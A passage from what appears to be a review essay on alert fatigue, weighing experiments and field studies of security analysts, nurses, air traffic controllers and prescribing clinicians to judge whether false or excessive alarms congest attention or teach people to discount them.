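None of these experiments resembles the work of a security analyst, who has to give a verdict on each alert. Layman and Roden (2023) came closer in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people at an American university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate each of 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. A guide listed innocent explanations, such as a mobile phone that connects through its home country. Nobody told participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

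One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 true and 43 false, a false-alarm share of 86%.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Median precision (share of escalated alarms that were true) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Median sensitivity (share of true alarms escalated) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Mean share of correct decisions | 0.75 | 0.76 |
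| Mean time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in sensitivity was not. The study could easily have missed a real difference in sensitivity, since each person in the second group had only seven true alarms to find. The two groups also reported the same average confidence in their decisions and did not differ significantly on any of six measures of workload, including mental effort and frustration.

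Precision fell mostly because a larger share of the second group's alarms were false. The averages imply that the first group escalated 78% of true alarms and about 28% of false ones. At those rates, a group facing 7 true and 43 false alarms would escalate five or six true ones and 12 false ones, for a precision of about 31%, almost exactly what the second group achieved. The second group escalated about 23% of its false alarms, a slightly smaller share than the first. This counts against Layman and Roden's suggestion that people in the second group escalated freely for fear of missing a threat, although one participant described doing so.

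The difference in time is the more important result for monitoring capacity, because it means that a source that becomes less accurate can congest a team without sending more alerts. A person could judge about 231 alarms an hour at 15.6 seconds each, but only about 168 at 21.4 seconds, a 27% drop in capacity. The effect on delays would be much larger in a busy team. If 150 alarms an hour arrived at random, the average time to clear one, using the queueing formula in the previous section, would be 44 seconds for the faster analyst and 3 minutes 20 seconds for the slower one.

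It is uncertain why the second group was slower. Layman and Roden suggest that its members put more effort into verification, or that they saw too few true alarms to learn to recognise one. A simpler possibility is that false alarms take longer to judge, because the analyst has to find the innocent explanation. If a true alarm took about 7.5 seconds and a false one about 23.7, the different proportions of true and false alarms in the two groups would produce the observed averages without any change in behaviour. Layman and Roden note that somebody still needs to compare the times for true and false alarms between the groups.

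Whichever explanation is right, the experiment measures the effect of the false-alarm share, not of load, because both groups had 50 alarms and no time limit. It also could not have detected much discounting, because participants had to respond to every alarm and so could not ignore any.

### Finding what is rare

Sensitivity does fall when real problems are even rarer. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people process 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60). An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Everyone handled the same number of emails, so load does not explain it.

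Layman and Roden think their study may have found no such loss because true alarms were far from rare in it, at 14% of the total. The tasks also differed, since a participant who must rule on each alarm at least looks for an attack every time, whereas a clerk handles email for other purposes. Sawyer and Hancock infer from the prevalence effect that as filters remove more attacks, people get worse at catching the ones that remain. Better filtering would then reduce both the number of attacks and the reviewer's sensitivity, so the net benefit would be smaller than the filter's accuracy alone suggests.

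Lack of practice may be part of the problem. In *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012) trained 38 people to spot threats among network events that appeared every four seconds. Threats made up 12% of the training events for 20 of them and 52% for the other 18. Both groups then took the same test, in which 32% of events were threats. Those who had trained with frequent threats caught 81% of them, while those who had trained with rare threats caught 37%. The two groups wrongly marked 8% and 4% of harmless events, respectively, which was not a significant difference.

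The participants' notes suggest why. A threat was any event that came from outside the company and had also set off an alert, and participants had to discover this rule themselves. The group with frequent threats paid attention to both features. The other group often looked for the word "malicious" in the description, an unreliable sign, and overlooked the alerts. This group had seen 30 threats during training, compared with 130 for the first group. After each round, participants learned how many threats they had caught, how many they had missed, and how many harmless events they had wrongly marked, but not which events had been threats.

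These people had never learned to recognise a threat, which is a different failure from the three explained at the start. They had not run out of time or stopped noticing the alerts, and they had no particular reason to distrust them. Fewer alerts would not have taught them to recognise threats, but realistic practice threats with feedback might have.

### Varying the load itself

In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues varied the rate of alarms independently of the share of alarms that mattered, as a test of overload requires. Messages from a real power station scrolled up a screen, and 45 people used a mouse to sort them into four kinds of target and everything else. A new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages were targets. In spare moments, participants judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched.

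The share of messages that were targets did not significantly affect how well people detected targets. People did worse with a message every second than with one every four or eight seconds, but there was no significant difference between the two slower rates. A congestible resource should behave this way, with performance falling only when the load is high. One message a second is realistic for a crisis, since Stanton and colleagues cite 50 to 300 alarms a minute during major incidents at nuclear power stations.

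The result is tentative because each combination of rate and share had only five participants, and the effect of rate barely reached significance. Shares of 2% to 10% cover a narrow range, so the experiment is weak evidence about a source whose alarms are mostly true. A person who has one second to read a message, move a mouse and click may also be limited by hand speed as much as by attention. Stanton and colleagues doubt that the rate would matter much if operators could go back over the alarms later, since the difficulty comes from sorting them in real time. Their participants could not let alarms queue during a burst and clear them afterwards.

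Extra alarms can even help, by making another alarm more believable. In *Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms*, people judged whether an alarm on a panel was true while other alarms around it were on or off. Their confidence or response rates rose from 23% to 97% as more of the panel lit up. Alarms that came on together got over 20% more "true" responses than the same number spread over as much as 32 seconds. This makes sense if one fault tends to set off several sensors, because each alarm is then evidence for the others. But knowing that the neighbouring alarms were unrelated only partly removed their influence. An added alert can therefore change the response to another without taking any time the other needed, so experiments on congestion have to separate the effect on believability from the effect on available time.

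When organisations cut alerts, they usually change both the number of alerts and their quality. Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) studied such a change in *SAIBERSOC*, in which 124 students acted as analysts on the real monitoring system of a European technical university. The researchers planted two attacks in the network traffic and compared a configuration named BADSOC with one named GOODSOC, which removed irrelevant alerts. They detected a difference in accuracy between the two. A manager deciding whether to tune the system needs that comparison, but it does not show whether GOODSOC helped because students had fewer alerts to read or because more of the alerts were worth reading. To find out, the researchers could have replaced the removed alerts with an equal number of relevant ones.

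### Students, short sessions and low stakes

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were students or other volunteers. Their inexperience matters less for some tasks. Layman and Roden point out that security centres often give triage to novices, and sorting messages by their wording needs little expertise. But an experienced analyst knows which machines on a network routinely set off false alarms, and may dismiss those alarms much faster than a student who has to consult the guide.

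Real stakes are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Layman and Roden rewarded everyone regardless of performance, and no senior colleague complained when participants escalated an alarm wrongly. Manzey and colleagues paid for correct decisions and set equal penalties for missing a fault and for acting on a false alarm, yet students still checked doubtful alarms far more often than the payments justified. The students may have taken the chemical plant scenario seriously, or they may have done what they thought participants in an experiment about alarms should do. If they did the latter, laboratory experiments underestimate how often busy staff ignore alarms.

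The sessions in these experiments were too short to study slow changes, such as the 36-week decline in responses to clinical-trial alerts described earlier. Participants in the impossible-travel experiment typically worked for 13 to 19 minutes, and the chemical plant trials ran in blocks of about 13 minutes. Layman and Roden found that people sped up as they worked, which could mean that they were learning or getting tired.

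Even the answers scored as correct in these experiments are less certain than they seem. Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, examined how people had answered each of the impossible-travel alarms. Only 16% of one group classified the hardest alarm correctly, and on at least one alarm the weakest participants did better than the strongest. Two of the difficult false alarms involved nearly impossible travel times within Europe. Escalating them counted as an error in the experiment, but a security manager might reasonably consider it prudent.

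The conditions that worry security teams most, in which very few alerts are connected with successful attacks, also take the longest to reproduce in a laboratory. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, about one alert in 10,000 was connected with a successful attack. At that rate, a participant who spent 21.4 seconds on each alert would need about 59 hours to encounter one such alert.

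## Observed responses of nurses and air traffic controllers

Researchers who film nurses or study radar records can see how people respond when real patients or aircraft are at risk and true alarms are as rare as usual. But they can't control conditions as they could in a laboratory. In a hospital, a noisy monitor, a very sick patient and a busy nurse often go together, so it is hard to tell which of them delayed a response.

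### Noisy monitors at a children's hospital

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours as they looked after 40 patients, half in intensive care with heart or lung failure and half on a general ward. Up to six cameras in a room covered the patient, the monitor, and every door and window through which staff could look in. The equipment produced 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

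The researchers wanted to know whether nurses respond more slowly to a patient whose monitor has recently produced many non-actionable alarms. They studied 647 alarms of types that could signal a threat to life, all of which sounded while no clinician was in the room. They measured how long it took the nurse to enter or look in.

| Non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Alarms timed | Median response | Time by which nurses had answered 75% | Modelled response time |
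|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, under 30 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| Intensive care, 30 to 79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward, under 30 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward, 30 to 79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled times tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward. In both places, the two noisier groups differed significantly from the quietest one but not from each other. The study is therefore better evidence of a gap between quiet and noisy monitors than of a delay that grows with each alarm.

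On the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms from the noisiest monitors within 8.3 minutes, but a quarter went unanswered for nearly an hour or longer. The median response was slightly faster than for the quietest monitors. If nurses had simply stopped noticing the noisiest monitors, that median should have been slower. They may have answered some alarms promptly and deliberately left others. Long absences could also explain the figures, because alarms that sound while a nurse is away all go unanswered until the nurse returns. With 58 alarms and only 20 ward patients in the whole study, a few such absences would be enough.

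These results fit learned discounting at least as well as congestion, because the researchers counted earlier alarms from the same patient, and the nurse may have learned to distrust that patient's monitor. The study could hardly test whether one patient's alarms slow the response to another's, because the researchers filmed two of the same nurse's patients at once on only three occasions.

Bonafide and colleagues also could not adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, because the study had too few nurses and patients. A restless toddler who is getting better may trigger many false alarms and also need the nurse less. Slow responses could also cause more alarms, since a loose sensor keeps setting them off until somebody fixes it. Bonafide and colleagues cite one earlier study of the question, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, in which nurses took longer to answer low-oxygen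 alarms from the quarter of orthopaedic patients with the most alarms. That study also compared patients who had many alarms with patients who had fewer.

### A larger study without the effect

Two years later the group published a study of 38 nurses and 100 children on one medical unit, large enough to adjust for other influences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Differences in staffing or illness may have produced the effect found in the earlier, smaller study. The effect may also exist only in some places, although the smaller study found it on a ward as well as in intensive care.

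Other things made a large difference. The table gives the adjusted median response times.

| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with several patients | 10.6 |
| Less than a year of experience | 4.4 | A year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient of the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
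| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | No such alarm | 10.7 |
| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

The staffing figures come closest to showing congestion. Nurses with several patients took three times as long to respond as nurses with one, as expected if caring for one child takes time from another. But hospitals usually assign a nurse to a single patient because that patient is very ill, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this difference in illness. Even if having more patients does slow nurses' responses, alarms may explain only a small part of the delay, because the other children also need medicines, feeding and conversation.

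Experienced nurses may have been slower because they had learned to discount the monitors, or because they were better at recognising harmless alarms. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) attributes slow responses partly to "chronic alarm fatigue", which would build up over a career and so would not depend on the previous two hours. But years of service only roughly measure how many alarms a nurse has heard, and senior nurses differ from new ones in other ways. The hospital's own summary, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, notes that response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift. Ordinary tiredness could cause that even without alarms.

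### When ignoring alarms is good triage

Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the larger study, about one in 235, were actionable. Nurses answered those 50 in about a minute on average. The study's lead author, Christopher Bonafide, told HealthDay that the nurses had done "a great job predicting which alarms were going to be important".

The nurses had to predict which alarms needed a response because they did not have time to investigate them all. In 551 hours of recorded video, each child's monitor produced about 21 alarms an hour. If a proper examination took two minutes, one child's alarms would take up 43 minutes of every hour. Three such children would need more than two hours of nursing per hour, not counting other care such as giving medicines. The true burden was smaller because nurses were already in the room for some of the alarms, but no nurse with several patients could have gone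 to check each one.

Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to mean a threat to life, Healio reports. Such rules would explain why nurses came quickly for lethal rhythms and for children who had needed help before, and slowly when a parent was there to call them. This discounting is more selective than that of the students in the chemical plant experiments when they could not check their alarms. A nurse who judged the monitor only by its overall record would find it right about 0.4% of the time and might ignore it altogether. Nurses who judge each alarm separately can ignore most of them and still respond to the ones that matter.

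Some of this apparent foresight may come from how researchers label alarms. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to an intervention or a bedside consultation, or if reviewers of the video thought it should have. If a child's oxygen level dips and a nurse arrives within a minute to reposition the child, the alarm is actionable. If the nurse is slow and the level recovers unaided, reviewers may label the same alarm non-actionable. If the larger study used the same rule, some alarms would have counted as actionable just because nurses responded promptly, although reviewers could also count problems that nurses missed, which limits this bias.

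The larger study is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Delays endangered none of the 100 children, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Nurses also knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 in the smaller study said they had responded faster because of the filming.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, found that nurses were similarly selective in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where every infant has a private room. Using cameras that took a picture every five seconds, they followed ten infants for 2,369 hours, in which the equipment produced 5,967 critical alarms, the most urgent kind. When an alarm sounded and no nurse was already in the room, one entered within 90 seconds 26% of the time.

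Overload probably does not explain the other 74%. These infants averaged 2.5 critical alarms an hour, and a nurse typically looked after two infants, so each nurse would have received about five an hour. Joshi and colleagues chose infants who were likely to produce many alarms, so the usual load was probably lighter. In a survey of 56 nurses on the unit, most did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle, although they thought they responded more slowly while caring for another infant or preparing medicines.

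Many alarms were over before anyone could have arrived. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm 6 seconds. Nurses who came within the 90 seconds took a median of 55 seconds. Each additional 20 seconds of alarm raised the odds of a response by 15%. It makes sense to wait briefly to see whether an alarm stops, but a long wait could be dangerous. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking spells of low oxygen of more than a minute with death or disability in very premature infants.

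Nurses' responses also varied with the type of alarm and the infant. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds of a response were 47% higher for slow-heartbeat alarms and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Nurses responded more to infants with acute problems, such as blood infections, than to those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms seldom called for action. How often an infant's monitor sounded made no obvious difference. Nurses came within 90 seconds for 12% of the alarms from the infant with the most (1,573), 16% from the infant with the second most (1,284), and 8% from the infant with the fewest (75). Ten infants are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in these figures that nurses ignore a monitor merely because it sounds often.

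The 26% also understates how many alarms nurses examined. A nurse could look at the infant's heart trace at the central station, decide that nothing was wrong and stay away. For monitoring capacity, this counts as examining the alarm, but the study recorded it as no response.

### One noisy patient and a noisy department

The Swedish emergency departments described earlier provide a rough test of whether alarms delay responses to other patients, because Johansson and colleagues counted alarms across whole departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds at high severity and 132 seconds at low severity. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour at five in the morning to 350 in the afternoon. Each added second of delay corresponds to 128 extra alarms an hour at high severity and 4.8 at low severity, so the 250 extra alarms would add 2 seconds to the high-severity median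 and 52 seconds to the low-severity median. The low-severity increase could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 81 seconds.

Comparing these effects with those at the children's hospital requires some assumptions. Suppose a typical patient there had 15 non-actionable alarms in two hours in the quietest group and 95 in the noisiest. The patient's nurse would then face 40 more alarms an hour in the noisiest group. The three Swedish departments had an average of about 17 nurses on duty in total, so if the slopes refer to all three together, 17 extra alarms an hour add about one per nurse.

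| Setting | Source of the alarms counted | Added delay for one more alarm per nurse per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Children's intensive care, 2015 | Same patient | About 9 seconds |
| Children's ward, 2015 | Same patient | About 12 seconds |
| Children's medical unit, 2017 | Same patient | None detected |
| Swedish departments, low severity | Whole department | About 3.5 seconds |
| Swedish departments, high severity | Whole department | About 0.1 seconds |

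The 2015 estimates are the largest, as expected if nurses mainly discount individual noisy monitors. But they are only about three times the Swedish low-severity figure, and the studies timed different responses. A Swedish nurse could respond by confirming the alarm, without necessarily examining the patient, while the children's nurses had to come to the room. Since the larger children's study found no effect, the table is weak evidence about which mechanism is stronger. In the table, the delay per alarm is small wherever the alarm is plainly urgent.

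The Swedish slopes could also be wrong in either direction. Departments had more staff when they had more alarms, which would hide congestion, while the general busyness of those hours would exaggerate it. For *Correlations between monitor alarm workload and overall workload in Swedish emergency departments*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2026) returned to the same departments and collected 184 surveys in which staff rated their overall workload and their alarm workload during the past hour, each from 0 to 6. The ratings had a correlation of 0.53, so one accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other.

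After adjustment for overall workload, staff reported more alarm workload in hours with more technical alarms, such as those for loose electrodes and lost signals. Neither the number of clinical alarms nor the number of patients made a detectable difference. Technical alarms therefore seem to burden staff beyond their overall workload, which is some evidence that useless alarms take up attention. However, these results reflect how work felt, and the same people rated both alarm workload and overall workload, so a bad hour could have raised both ratings. Most hours were also fairly quiet, with a median alarm workload of 1.4 out of 6.

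### Assigning the load at random

*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) studied telemetry watchers, who follow many patients' heart rhythms on screens away from the bedside. The trial randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses from cardiac units to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation, so that busy hours and sick patients would not confound the effect of patient load. Participants documented events and made phone calls as they would at work. At some point, one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood.

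Watchers with more patients took longer to report the cardiac arrest, and those with 48 patients failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often than those with any smaller number. Sicker patients cannot explain this, since the emergency was the same for everyone, and learned distrust is a poor explanation for missing a cardiac arrest on a screen. Among these hospital studies, this is the clearest evidence that monitoring capacity can be congested. But watchers with 48 patients had more traces to scan, calls to make and events to judge, so the trial doesn't show how much of the delay came from alerts. Each group had only eight or nine people.

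Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) ran simulated heart-rhythm emergencies in working hospital units and again found that nurses responded more slowly when they reported a higher workload. Unlike at the children's hospital, experience made no difference. Without random assignment, they could not fully separate the effect of workload from other influences on the units.

### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft may soon come closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities to see whether false alerts produced a cry-wolf effect. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft changed course, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation.

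Overall, 47% of the alerts controllers received were false. Facilities where a larger share of alerts were false did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry-wolf effect "appeared to be absent". Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

The study compared facilities by how often their alerts were false, which tests whether controllers discount unreliable alerts. It did not test whether controllers respond worse when they receive more alerts, so it is not evidence against congestion. With only five facilities, it also had little power to detect a modest effect. If controllers had usually spotted the conflict themselves, their trust in the alert mattered little, and controllers who relied on alerts might respond differently.

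Conditions in the control room favoured responding to alerts. About half of the alerts were true, compared with the 1% of clinical alarms that were actionable on the children's ward in 2015. When a collision is at stake, a one-in-two chance is far more than enough to justify a response. Controllers can also check an alert with little effort, because their job is to watch the display on which the aircraft appear. The children's nurses received a text message with a room number and the word "monitor", and often had to stop other work and walk to find out more. Students in the chemical plant experiments also ignored few alarms when checking was quick and they were not too busy.

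*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found no visible controller response to most alerts, many of which were very brief, like the alarms in the Dutch newborn unit. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on which alerts controllers had responded to, so it cannot show that controllers were right to ignore the rest.

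*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a system covering West African upper airspace. Experts classified 313 of them as false. The alerts came over 11 months, slightly less than one a day, so controllers there would have time to check every alert. If they stopped responding, distrust would be a much more likely reason than congestion.

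## Logs of overridden and unexamined alerts

Most studies that film nurses or replay radar tracks cover thousands of alerts at most. Software that raises alerts usually logs them too, so researchers can study millions over several years. A typical entry in prescribing software records the time, the type of alert, the patient, the clinician, and whether the clinician accepted or dismissed the alert. Researchers can use these entries to calculate an override rate for each clinician, month and type of alert.

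The log does not show whether a dismissal was right. A doctor who dismisses a warning that two drugs together can raise a patient's potassium may have checked the potassium level that morning or may have clicked without reading, and the log entry is the same in both cases. Logs also rarely show how rushed the doctor was, or whether the doctor followed the advice in another way, such as ordering the recommended test by hand.

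Logs can even misrecord what clinicians did. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, examined prescribing alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. The alerts were lines of text that required no response, and the log counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged. The researchers read the medical records behind 382 alerts, of which the log classed 200 as overridden and 182 as not. Doctors had often withdrawn an order after an alert and entered the same order again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as not overridden had been overridden.

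### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues used logs to test competing explanations of alert fatigue. They studied 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary-care centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. During 430,803 visits, the software showed these clinicians 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts. Reminders recommended care such as a vaccine or a diabetes test, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. Drug alerts warned of allergies or drug interactions. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

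The researchers calculated each clinician's average acceptance rate and compared clinicians with high and low rates. The table gives their results for reminders. The last column adjusts for the other factors, and its percentages are relative, so a 30% fall from an acceptance rate of 20% would leave 14%.

| What differed between clinicians | Acceptance, clinicians above the median | Acceptance, clinicians below the median | Adjusted difference in acceptance |
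|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% | 10% lower for each extra five percentage points |
| Drug alerts per visit | 22.7% | 19.8% | 91% higher for each extra drug alert |
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% | No significant difference |

The first row looks like congestion, because a fixed amount of attention would produce roughly this result. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and, at an acceptance rate of 21%, would accept 0.67 reminders per visit. With one more reminder and a 30% lower rate, the clinician would accept 0.62, and with one fewer reminder and a correspondingly higher rate, 0.66. Clinicians thus accepted about two reminders every three visits, almost regardless of how many they received.

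But the same pattern would appear if only about two reminders every three visits were worth acting on. Clinicians who received more reminders would then have received more useless ones, and would have been right to accept a smaller share. Choosing between these explanations would require judging whether the additional reminders deserved a response, and Ancker and colleagues had too many alerts, more than a million, to do that.

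Causation might also run the other way, with ignored reminders leading to more reminders per visit and more repeats. If a doctor ignores a reminder about a vaccine, the patient is still unvaccinated at the next visit, and the reminder may well appear again. Comparing the same clinician's responses on visits with few and many reminders would remove some of this problem, because the clinician's general habits would be the same on both. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, so their 30% figure does not show that the same doctor pays less attention when a sixth reminder appears.

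### Repeats and busy years

Ancker and colleagues used repeated reminders as a stand-in for uninformative alerts, counting a reminder as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats if they had dismissed the first reminder, and 52% if they had accepted it. They may have had lasting reasons for many of these dismissals, for instance if a patient had refused a vaccine and was unlikely to reconsider by the next visit.

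We can use the repeated alerts to approximate the second comparison described at the start, which keeps the number of alerts the same and varies the share that are useless. The result in the table supports discounting more than overload as the explanation, provided that it reflects a change in behaviour and not just the low acceptance rate of the repeats.

A rough calculation suggests that low acceptance of repeats explains only part of the 10% adjusted difference. If clinicians accept 12% of repeats and 24% of other reminders, raising the share of repeats from 26% to 31% lowers overall acceptance by about 3%. Repeats may have made clinicians less willing to accept other reminders too. Or, as before, clinicians who ignored reminders may have caused more repeats.

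The lack of a relationship with yearly visits is only weak evidence against overload, because overload depends on how much work arrives in an hour, which the yearly total hardly measures. A doctor who works one day a week sees few patients in a year but may be just as rushed on that day as a full-time colleague. Many of the clinicians probably worked part-time, since the middle half of them ranged from 630 to 2,287 visits a year. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

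### Do drug alerts crowd out reminders?

Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, the opposite of what would happen if the two kinds of alert simply competed for attention. The median clinician received only 0.7 drug alerts per visit, so the 91% increase corresponds to more than doubling the usual number, but even a smaller increase would contradict that prediction.

Ancker and colleagues suspect that some other difference between clinicians explains the result. Patients who take many drugs set off many drug alerts and may also need more of the care that reminders recommend. The relationship was not significant before the researchers adjusted for other factors, which is another reason for caution.

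The timing of the alerts makes this a poor test in any case. A reminder usually appears when the clinician opens the record, whereas a drug alert appears later, when the clinician prescribes. The drug alert can't take time from a reminder that the clinician has already dealt with, although a tiring series of drug alerts in the morning could affect how the clinician responds to reminders in the afternoon. It makes more sense to test whether reminders affect responses to drug alerts, because reminders come first and could use up the clinician's attention. Here too, clinicians who received more reminders per visit were more likely to accept drug alerts, by 49% for each extra reminder. But clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so this estimate is based on very few acceptances.

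Other research is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Miller and colleagues of alerts about interactions with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Expert reviewers judged which overrides were inappropriate, and the only factor that predicted inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence of crowding than a falling acceptance rate, because the reviewers separated mistaken dismissals from sensible ones, but the study was small. Ancker and colleagues also cite a review by van der Sijs and colleagues and a later study by Bryant and colleagues, neither of which found that override rates rose with the number of alerts.

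Acceptance also differed by who received the alert. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors 0.2%, and the difference remained after adjustment for how ill their patients were. One explanation Ancker and colleagues offer is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology. An alert that is redundant for a doctor may be useful to someone else, so two people with equal time can be right to respond to it differently.

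### Responses over time

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation to the six new reminders that had enough data, using monthly acceptance rates from 46 clinicians. One was the flu reminder described earlier. Of the other five, acceptance of two rose slowly for about six months and then slowly declined, and three showed no clear pattern. However, the clinicians already received thousands of alerts a year and may have become desensitised to reminders in general before these six arrived.

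*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012), the study of recruitment alerts mentioned at the start, found a clearer decline among 178 physicians over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues say the response rate fell by about 2.7% a week, but Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* reports 2.7% every two weeks. The two-week figure fits the results better. From a starting rate of about 50%, a relative fall of 2.7% a week would leave 19% after 36 weeks, while the same fall every two weeks would leave 31%. The final rate was 35%, because the decline levelled off.

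The levelling-off fits learned discounting better than desensitisation. Responses fell further among community physicians than among university physicians, who may have had more interest in recruiting patients for research. This difference would be less likely if repetition alone had dulled attention.

Referrals to the trial fell much more steeply than responses, from about 33% to 9%. By the end, physicians still answered a third of the alerts but rarely referred a patient. They may have answered with less care, or they may already have considered most of their suitable patients. A log of responses alone would have missed most of this change, and the referral data don't show why it happened. The trial alert also asked physicians to help a research project, whereas most of Ancker and colleagues' reminders concerned the patient's own care. That may be why only the trial alert clearly lost its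 effect.

### How many overrides are right

Some researchers have also asked experts to judge whether individual overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and experts judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The experts, usually pharmacists or physicians, compared the clinician's stated reason with the patient's chart and published guidelines. They accepted "will monitor", a common reason, if monitoring made sense for that patient.

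The study by Nanji and colleagues, which covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, shows that we can learn little from an override rate alone. The last column gives the share of all alerts that clinicians wrongly dismissed, which is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly dismissed |
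|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would see little difference between the two and might switch off the kidney alerts, when it should find out why clinicians disregard them.

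Ray and colleagues argue of the same study that fatigue would be a more convincing explanation if clinicians overrode all types of alert at similar rates. The differences suggest instead that clinicians misjudged certain alerts, perhaps because the design did not make the danger clear. This is a fair argument against a general loss of attention, but it doesn't exclude overload. A doctor with too little time may look at some types of alert and skip others, as the Swedish nurses seemed to do when they attended to urgent alarms first. If the doctor chooses badly, override rates will differ between types even though the cause is a shortage of time.

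Expert judgements of whether an override was appropriate are also imperfect. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of drug interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from none to 95%. Some of this variation must reflect different alerts and patients, but some probably reflects different standards. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same criteria but not that the criteria were right.

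Even accurate alerts are often irrelevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, studied a German university hospital that had already adjusted its software to reduce unnecessary alerts. The software still produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Pharmacists checked 647 of them, mostly ones that the software rated severe, and found the content correct in 83%. But only 105 (16%) were relevant to the patient. For example, a correct warning that two drugs can raise potassium was not relevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

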